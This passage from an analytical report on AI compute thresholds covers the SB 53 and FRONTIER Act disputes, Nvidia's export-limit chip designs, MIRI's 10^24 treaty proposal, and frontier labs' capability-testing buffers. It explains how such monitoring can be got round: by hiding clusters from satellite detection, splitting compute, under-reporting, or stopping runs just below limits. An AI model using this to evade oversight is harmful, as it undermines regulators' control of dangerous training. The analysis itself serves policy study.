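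The formula assumes a constant rate, but McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. If methods became 6 times as efficient in the first year and 12 times in the second, a margin of 100 would last about 2.1 years, compared with 2.6 years at a constant sixfold rate. A margin based on the average rate of past years is therefore likely to run out sooner than planned.

### The dispute over 10^25

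Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should be 10^25 operations. McCandlish says the company regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although he can't know how much compute other companies' models used.

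In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks responded with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November he added that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals. EconoTimes puts the compute of the leading models at about 10^27 operations, or about 100 times the proposed threshold.

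Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened that comparison. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier had used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. Even if the largest models use 10^27, a threshold set close to them would miss many models of nearly the same ability.

Sacks's point about startups is stronger. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, which a well-funded startup can afford. The price will fall as chips improve, so Sacks is right to say "eventually" in his objection. How much this matters for startups depends on what the law requires. A startup could probably manage a short report on each model, but yearly audits might be a serious expense.

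Safety advocates disliked the draft for other reasons. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have to go to court to block a dangerous model. He also calls the bill "remarkably rigid" because it would override state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part about state laws. A lower threshold does little good if the duties it triggers are weak, and both bills would make it hard to tighten the rules later.

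### Revenue tests and scheduled revision

Legislators can lower a compute threshold without covering most startups if they also set a minimum size for developers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors already rely on such a minimum. One of them, Scott Franklin, says the bill covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). To meet the bill's $1 billion test, a company would have to spend enough to pay for 140 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at 2024 costs. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would therefore bring few startups into the upper two tiers.

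The lowest tier has no such test, so a startup with one model above 10^25 operations would have to publish reports on it and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Congress could exempt small developers from the paperwork but keep them subject to emergency orders, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company owns it and the orders would burden only the developers that receive them.

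Tests based on revenue can also miss developers that spend heavily but sell little. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would not be a large developer under California's law or the FRONTIER Act, because both require revenue. A test that a company could meet through either spending or revenue would cover the laboratory.

A law could keep the threshold up to date by dividing it by 3 every year unless a regulator published evidence for a different rate. Developers would know future thresholds in advance, and a delay in Congress would no longer weaken the rule. Starting from 10^25 operations, the threshold would fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. If the law divided by 6 each year instead, it would fall to 4.6 × 10^22, which is about $32,000 of computing at 2024 prices. Many university groups could afford that, so the size test would almost entirely determine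 who had to comply.

Exempting small developers is safe only while they can't afford to build a dangerous model. If training one takes 10^27 operations today and better methods cut that number to a sixth each year, it will take 10^25 operations in about two and a half years, and the computing will cost $7 million or less.

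## Export limits on AI chips and products designed just below them

Since October 2022, the United States has used numerical limits to decide which AI chips companies may sell to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has twice designed new chips that fall just within the limits. Unlike AI developers, who rarely publish the training compute of their models, chip makers publish detailed specifications, so outsiders can see how close a chip is to a limit and what performance its maker gave up to meet it.

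### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

Under *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip needed a license for China only if it reached both of two limits. One was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips. The other was a score of 4,800, where the score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

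Nvidia's A100 was only just covered by the rule. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link speed is exactly 600. Nvidia could exempt the chip by lowering either number, and it reduced the link speed while leaving the arithmetic speed unchanged. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that the resulting chip, the A800, had a link speed of 400. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*.

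The H800 was the same kind of substitute for the newer H100. Lenovo Press lists its link speed as 400 gigabytes per second and its 16-bit speed as 1,513 trillion operations per second. The 16-bit figure is double what the chip reaches without a shortcut for data with many zeros. At the lower speed, the H800 scores about 12,100, two and a half times the limit, but it needed no license because its links were slow enough.

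Slower links hurt training because the chips in a large run constantly exchange results. If the chips spend 15% of their time waiting for data, cutting the link speed by a third makes those waits 1.5 times as long and the whole run about 7.5% longer. The real loss may have been greater, as the title of TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100* suggests. Even at 70% of the A100's performance, a buyer could replace seven A100s with ten A800s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

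### The second tier

A year later, the bureau had learned that chips outside its limits were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) renamed the score "total processing performance", or TPP, and kept the limit of 4,800. It also dropped the link speed test, as the National Law Review notes, so a slow link no longer exempted a chip, and the A800 and H800 became restricted.

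The bureau also worried that buyers would combine many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, to match the computing power of a restricted chip. It therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more.

The bureau created a second tier below these limits for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The bureau thought a buyer with enough money could still train large AI systems on them. Companies could export these chips to China without a license, but had to notify the bureau first and give it 25 days to object.

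For a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, the second tier gave the bureau a margin of a factor of 2 in processing performance below the license requirement. The H100's processor has an area of about 814 square millimeters. A processor of that size with a TPP just under 4,800 would have a density of 5.90, just inside the tier's upper limits. Without the second tier, Nvidia could have sold such a chip to China freely. With it, the most powerful chip of that size that Nvidia could sell without notifying anyone had a TPP just under 2,400.

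### The H20

Two weeks after the bureau published the new rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three more chips for China, which it described as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. The most powerful of the three, the H20, has a peak speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market*. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, about 1% below the second tier, and its density, about 2.9, is also below the tier.

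| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Needed a license for China under the 2022 rule | Restricted under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 12,100 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia made $17.1 billion in sales, or 13% of its revenue, in China and Hong Kong in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Quartz. It could have built a chip for that market with nearly twice the H20's performance and notified the bureau, but it didn't. This suggests that even a requirement as light as notification can change a chip's design, although Nvidia may have cared less about the paperwork than about the chance that the bureau would object.

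The second tier weakened the chip for training. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the H20 has 15% of its processing performance, a far deeper cut than Nvidia made in the A800. But Patel and colleagues reported that one of the new chips ran a trained language model over 20% faster than the H100. A model writes one token at a time, and memory speed often matters more for this than arithmetic speed. The bureau had set no limit on memory speed. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster links than the A800, since the rule no longer limited link speed.

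### The rules up to late 2026

The US government later required a license for the H20 too, and approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the policy for much stronger chips, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

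How far the H200 exceeds the old rule's thresholds depends on which threshold is used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that the H200 has nine times more processing power than the old thresholds allowed. That is right for a TPP of 1,600, the lowest that the 2023 rule could restrict. But the H200's TPP, which is about the same as the H100's, is only 6.6 times the 2,400 that the H20 was designed to stay below, and 3.3 times the upper limit of 4,800.

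The bureau made the January 2026 limit hard to design around by applying it only to chips already on sale in the United States. AMD's published speeds give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, as close to that limit as the H20 was to 2,400. But AMD had launched the MI325X in 2024, so officials must have set the limit to fit the chip.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice it had known about since at least 2023. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for chips going to any data center that will supply a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.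 At 40% utilization, those chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly less than the EU's threshold for a single model.

The bureau also began requiring licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought buyers there might pass the chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in deals with Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Meanwhile, the bureau's head had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

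### French firms with 49 employees

A few chips from one company are a small sample. Economists have much better data on French firms, which take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that more than twice as many firms have 49 employees as have 50. They estimated that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor, so a fairly small cost was enough to produce a large cluster of firms just below the threshold.

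The employee counts come from tax records, which can't show why a firm has 49 employees. One owner may have stopped hiring, another may have put new staff in a second company, and a third may have 55 employees and report 49. A regulator would see the same number in each case but need a different remedy for each.

### Design, splitting and false reporting

Nvidia acted lawfully in designing chips for China that fell just below the limits, like the firm that stops hiring. A wider margin works well here because a chip just below a lower limit is weaker. The second tier halved the performance of the best chip Nvidia could sell without notifying the bureau. But the margin covers only what the regulator measures, so a designer can make up some of the loss elsewhere, as Nvidia did with the H20's memory. Regulators can respond by measuring more, as the bureau did in January 2026 when it included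 memory speed.

A company can split its computing across data centers so that each stays below the limit while the total exceeds it. If the bureau halved its 12 million threshold, a Chinese company would need to rent from twice as many data centers, which would be inconvenient but would not cap the total. Counting the data centers together works better, and the November rule does this for linked ones. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule's combined count applies to them.

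Lowering a threshold does not restrict a chip or system that has been relabelled to fit an exemption. The 2023 rule does not restrict chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are not "designed or marketed" for data centers, and the November rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. The EU's compute count allows similar exclusions, because providers can leave out failed experiments and auxiliary models.

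A wider margin helps against false reporting only when the lie is small. A developer who reports half of its true compute only halves the margin, but one who hides an entire run can use any amount, and a smuggler can ship Nvidia's best chip as easily as the H20. A lower limit may even lead to more false reporting, since more people would gain by lying. Inspection is a better remedy. In 2022 the bureau took a chip's speed from the manufacturer's brochure, but exporters using the January 2026 policy must have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment. Nobody yet has an equivalent test for training compute.

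### Models just below a compute threshold

There is no good public evidence that any developer has kept a model just below a compute threshold to avoid the rules. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, but avoidance is a poor explanation because Anthropic has been lobbying to lower the threshold, which would cover more of them. Developers have other reasons to train smaller models, which cost less to train and run and can match older, larger ones as methods improve. Some models may also be near a threshold because legislators chose a number close to the leading models of the time, much as officials set the 2026 chip limit just above the MI325X.

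Outsiders would probably miss a cluster of models just below a threshold, so the lack of evidence for one is not very reassuring. Suppose ten models were close to a threshold and developers avoided it as much as French firms avoid reaching 50 employees. About seven would be below it. But if developers ignored the threshold and each model was equally likely to fall on either side, seven or more would still be below it 17% of the time. Outside estimates of compute can also be wrong by a factor of four, which would hide a cluster even in a much larger sample.

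A developer could get under a compute threshold more easily than Nvidia got under the export limits, because it would only have to stop training a little early, not design and manufacture a new chip. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could get under the EU's threshold by cutting it to 9.9 × 10^24, or about 6% less. If methods become three times as efficient each year, about three weeks of progress would make up the difference.

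Avoidance is rare, probably because current thresholds mostly trigger paperwork and testing. A company that already has one model above the threshold gains little by keeping another below it, because it can reuse much of its safety work. The temptation to stay below is greatest for a smaller company whose largest model would only just cross the threshold.

A ban would give every leading developer a reason to stop just short of the limit. The strongest legal models would then probably use almost all the compute allowed, and developers would probably put their effort into whatever the limit doesn't cover, such as better data or more computation when the model runs. A margin that looks large enough for an ordinary model of that size could be too small for one that a company has spent years optimizing to fit under the limit.

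## A proposed treaty limit of 10^24 operations

The most detailed proposal for a compute ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues on its technical governance team want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in American law, and several existing models used more compute than it allows. They describe the number as a best guess and expect negotiators to revise it.

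### Terms of the ban

A developer who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Anyone can train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval.

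A separate ban applies to post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training normally means further training after a model's main run, but here it also covers any new training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these models, and governments can't recall those, but the 10^23 limit would at least stop people from making large improvements to them.

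The head of the technical body could change any of these limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This process would be much faster than the FRONTIER Act's reviews, and it would allow the limits to fall as well as rise. An earlier treaty draft by Miotti and Wasil would have countries review the limit at least once a year, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

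### Why the limit is below the leading models

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of limit. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody knows that until the models have been trained. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs either. Scaling laws predict only loss, which means little until researchers connect it to a real ability, such as doing AI research unaided. They have tried to do this with benchmark scores, which helps only if the benchmark resembles the real task. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

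MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison is a good argument for stopping early, but it doesn't justify a specific limit, since it would support 10^23 just as well as 10^24.

Stopping early matters because governments can raise a limit that turns out to be too low, but may be unable to undo the effects of one that was too high. Barnett, who helped write the agreement, points out in his August 2026 paper that training a large model leaves copies of it on many chips, along with versions saved earlier in the run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If such a model were dangerous, governments would have to monitor small clusters all over the world as well as the large ones used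 for training.

Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a more dangerous one, or if someone could modify it to do so. D, the compute at which danger begins, is therefore probably lower than the compute needed for superintelligence.

The limit is below the leading models partly to allow for delay. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after the team proposed it in late 2025, and by then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable. If the largest models of 2025 used about 10^26 FLOP, as outsiders roughly estimate, and none of them was dangerous in the relevant sense, then D was at least 10^26 with the methods of the time, and the limit had a margin of at least a factor of 100. The table shows how much of that minimum margin would remain after two years, using the range of rates that Barnett cites and the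 sixfold estimate from the *Rosetta Stone* study.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lowest possible D after two years | Guaranteed margin of a 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.03 |

The true margin could be much larger, because D may be far above anything developers had trained in 2025. But at the fastest rate, the harmlessness of the 2025 models would no longer be evidence that the limit was safe.

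This reasoning resembles the toxicologists' practice of dividing a harmless dose by 100. It partly answers the objection that MIRI chose a limit without any estimate of danger, because the limit is set relative to the largest models that seem safe. How far below them to set it is still a judgment call. In the comments on MIRI's post, a reader suggested that the EU and California had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than through safety analysis. A member of the team agreed and said the post had focused on the safety analysis. That analysis gives good reasons for a limit below the leading models, but it would support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 about as well.

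### Two bets

MIRI acknowledges that the world would be making two bets by adopting these limits. The first is that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. The second is that secret research after the agreement won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. The second number is lower because inspectors would check the methods used in every declared run above 10^22 FLOP, so someone with an illegal new method could hide it most easily in a smaller run.

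Secret advances make the second bet riskier over time, but not the first, which concerns only methods that already exist. If D is 10^26 when the agreement takes effect, secret research would have to make training 10,000 times as efficient to bring D down to 10^22. That would take more than eight years if efficiency tripled every year, or a little over two years if it rose sixtyfold every year. A secret group would probably make slower progress than today's AI industry, which has many more researchers and can test its ideas at full scale.

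Both bets are about superintelligence, but a weaker model could also make the second one fail. A model that could do AI research on its own would probably take less compute to train than a superintelligence, and people could use it to find the more efficient methods that the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Sixteen chips and 730 days

The bets also depend on nobody training a model on a large hidden cluster. Under the agreement, owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. MIRI says a cluster of this size would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and that someone might notice such a long run.

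Scher and colleagues give the assumptions behind this figure, which are 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about twice as many 8-bit ones. The speed of the cluster is then

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 731 days, so the figure is correct. The same computation would take about two and a half years at 40% utilization, or four years at 50% utilization with 16-bit arithmetic.

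However, anyone willing to break the agreement could hide more than 16 chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data center must be to be hard to find. They conclude that satellites can usually find one with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with MIRI's assumptions about speed.

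| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in one year | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.1 × 10^26 | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |

The 730-day figure is therefore reassuring only if people follow the 16-chip rule. A cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the limit in less than two weeks, and the site might look like an ordinary commercial building from above.

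A treaty can increase its margin only so far by lowering its limit, because some compute can stay hidden from inspectors. If inspectors can find only clusters of 10,000 chips or more, a violator with slightly fewer could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, whether the legal limit is 10^24 or 10^26. The margin against that violator is D divided by the compute that can stay hidden, so it increases with better detection but doesn't depend on T, the legal limit. If D is 10^26, about 3,200 hidden chips would be enough to reach it in a year.

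A lower limit does increase the margin for everyone whose chips the inspectors can see, which would probably be most of the industry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That is still hundreds of times more than a violator would need in the example above, although the missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place.

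There is little evidence on detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their figure of 10,000 chips is based on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a country tried to conceal it. Scher and colleagues would supplement satellites with sales records, interviews, whistleblower protections and inspections at 24 hours' notice.

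The 16-chip rule is the hardest part to enforce, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor clusters of that size reliably. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. About 50 of these cards, which anyone can buy in shops, would therefore match 16 H100s.

Another reader of MIRI's post thought it possible that superintelligence needs only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in a little over a day, and argued that governments should choose a plan that doesn't require enforcing such a low limit. If D is that low, no compute limit can work, because there are too many chips to monitor. There is no good evidence that D is that low with current methods, but it could fall toward that level as methods improve.

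### Restrictions on research

The agreement would therefore also restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training a model across scattered clusters, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Without these restrictions, algorithmic progress would use up even a hundredfold margin within a few years. Governments could keep lowering the compute limit, but they would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If efficiency tripled each year, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the threshold would reach a single chip in about a year and a half. After that, governments would have to monitor ordinary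 computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

A single discovery can also suddenly use up much of a margin. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would reduce a margin of 10 to about 1.4, with little warning for regulators who had planned for a steady threefold gain each year.

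Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the research rules because few people can do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, whom officials could interview regularly. They admit that a small group exploring a completely different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

AI systems that can do research would be a bigger problem. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate their work. The agreement would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, the team thought those models couldn't contribute much to building a superintelligence. That assumption becomes less safe the longer governments wait to sign, because the models that remain in use will be more capable.

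Barnett describes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He also thinks there will be no clear sign that governments have waited too long, so he wants them to start tracking chips now, before they decide on a ban. Tracking seems sensible even for governments that doubt they will ever want a ban, since they could not impose one quickly without knowing where the chips are.

### What the ban would give up

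MIRI concedes that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". It replies mainly that people would keep the models they already have. The technical body could also permit training above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, although either the United States or China could veto an exception.

These exceptions would preserve many of the benefits of specialized AI. The main loss would be better general-purpose models, which the agreement would forbid until its members lifted the ban, possibly decades later. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Many people who believed the chance was that high would agree, but someone who put it at one in a million would probably reject the ban at any level of compute. Much of the disagreement about the limit is therefore about how likely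 extinction is.

### Higher limits

Other proposals would give up less. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four that set a specific limit, and the highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the proposal for 10^21 FLOP, later co-wrote one for 10^27, a limit a million times as high.

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre also proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP, with mandatory reporting above 10^25. He notes that 10^27 was more than any existing system had used. The limit is therefore much less restrictive than MIRI's, but nobody had tested a model close to it. Its margin is below 1 unless D is above 10^27, and the safety of smaller models is weak evidence that D is that high.

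Aguirre concedes that a compute limit probably won't prevent dangerous general-purpose AI "unless it is quite low", and that better algorithms may force governments to lower the limit. He uses it mainly as a backstop against superintelligence, and relies on other rules for weaker systems. Developers would be strictly liable for harm caused by systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. They would also need licenses, and for the most powerful systems they would have to guarantee safety before development began. Liability would come too late for an irreversible catastrophe, so preventing one would depend largely on the licenses.

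Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP is easier to enforce than MIRI's, because reaching it would take 100,000 H100s about four months on MIRI's assumptions, and a data center of that size is hard to hide. It also comes with a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on the computation an AI system can use when it runs, equal to about 100,000 H100s at full 16-bit speed. MIRI's draft has no such limit for existing models, so a developer could try to make them more capable by letting them reason for longer.

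In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest an initial ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. An expert panel would revise it whenever a model matched an earlier test result with less compute. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 2 × 10^24, the panel might divide the limit by five. The researchers want "a substantial safety margin" until tests become more precise, but they don't say how large. Their method could keep a margin from shrinking as algorithms improve, if the tests track the dangerous abilities. But the panel would still have to choose the first limit without knowing D.

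## Test intervals and buffers in AI companies' capability policies

AI companies test models for dangerous abilities at intervals rather than continuously, because serious tests take a long time and often require extra training. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold between two rounds of tests. It can also gain abilities after the last round, when someone gives it better tools or trains it further. Companies try to allow for both by acting while a model is still somewhat below the threshold, and they call that distance a buffer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both initially defined the buffer numerically, but Anthropic dropped its number after about a year.

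### A test every 4x and a buffer of 6x

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, sorting models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. A level 3 model would either make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if the security measures for the next level were not ready in time.

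The company would test for level 3 each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress) had grown fourfold, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach level 3.

If a model reaches level 3 at effective compute D, the warning comes at D/6. In the worst case, a model is just below D/6 at one test and triggers no warning. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold to two-thirds of D, leaving a margin of 1.5 times. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the test interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests. If a run took 60 days to reach two-thirds of D at a steady pace, it would take another 30 days to reach D.

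If Anthropic decided after a warning that the tests had been too cautious, it could write new ones, but it had to update the policy with the board's approval before resuming training. If the model had already passed level 3, staff would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

Capability tests don't measure compute, so Anthropic had to turn the factor of 6 into a pass mark. For autonomy, it listed five example tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as breaking into a deliberately flawed copy of its own online service. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic called the 50% mark conservative and said it was meant to implement the buffer, but gave no calculation linking 50% to a factor of 6.

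Luck also affects a test like this. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task has a 65% chance of passing it in ten attempts, since 1 − 0.9^10 is 0.65. If it had that success rate on all five tasks and the results were independent, it would pass three or more about 77% of the time, so the company would see no warning in almost one round in four.

### Measuring effective compute

By Anthropic's definition, a model's effective compute is approximately the number of operations its training would have needed if methods had not improved. Researchers estimate it by comparing old and new methods, as they do for algorithmic progress. If a company doubles its actual compute and its methods also become twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold and a test is due, although the number of operations has only doubled. A legal threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations does not adjust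 for more efficient methods.

The estimate depends on which measure of performance researchers use. In 2023 Anthropic suggested using loss on test data. Loss misses many gains from fine-tuning and tools, so the policy also required a test every three months.

In the next version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of tests in areas related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. These tests more directly measure the capabilities people fear, but someone has to choose the weights. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another measure. It still measured improvements in fine-tuning and prompting by elapsed time, because it had no more precise way to measure their effect.

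### Google DeepMind's 6x interval

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, used nearly the same scheme. The company defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk without further safeguards. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design "early warning" tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a critical level.

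DeepMind's scheme left less room than Anthropic's because the interval was as large as the buffer. A model that fell just short of the early warning threshold could grow sixfold and reach the critical level by the next test, leaving no margin for the time the tests take. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* also pointed out that the interval was only an aim, not a commitment.

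Both companies' schemes had a further weakness, because compute and fine-tuning can improve at the same time. A model could gain almost a full interval of compute and almost three months of fine-tuning progress before either rule required a test. Together, these gains could carry it past the critical level under Google DeepMind's numbers, and would do so under Anthropic's unless the fine-tuning was worth less than a factor of 1.5.

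### What tools, prompts and fine-tuning were worth in 2023

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared published results for models with and without such an improvement. They estimated how many times as much training compute the unimproved model would have needed to match the improved one, and called this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each math problem, and a second model trained to spot correct answers picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

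When no larger model allowed a direct comparison, the estimate required fitting a curve. In one case, better feedback for the model that checks the answers raised a math score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times as much compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

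| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | Many benchmarks |
| Letting it use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | Facts, math and questions about dates |
| Running it as an agent that plans and revises its work | More than 10 | Programming |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | Math problems |
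| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 to more than 67 | Science and math |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and ratings | None to more than 3,900 | Language tasks and following instructions |

Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. The fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model, so many people could afford it. Some methods used more compute each time the model ran. For instance, generating and checking 100 answers took about 200 times as much compute as generating one.

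Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had low confidence in the individual figures. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best. A very large gain can also mean that more training compute hardly helps on that benchmark, which makes any other improvement look huge by comparison. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain from several methods would be much smaller than the product of their separate gains. However, larger models often benefited more than smaller ones.

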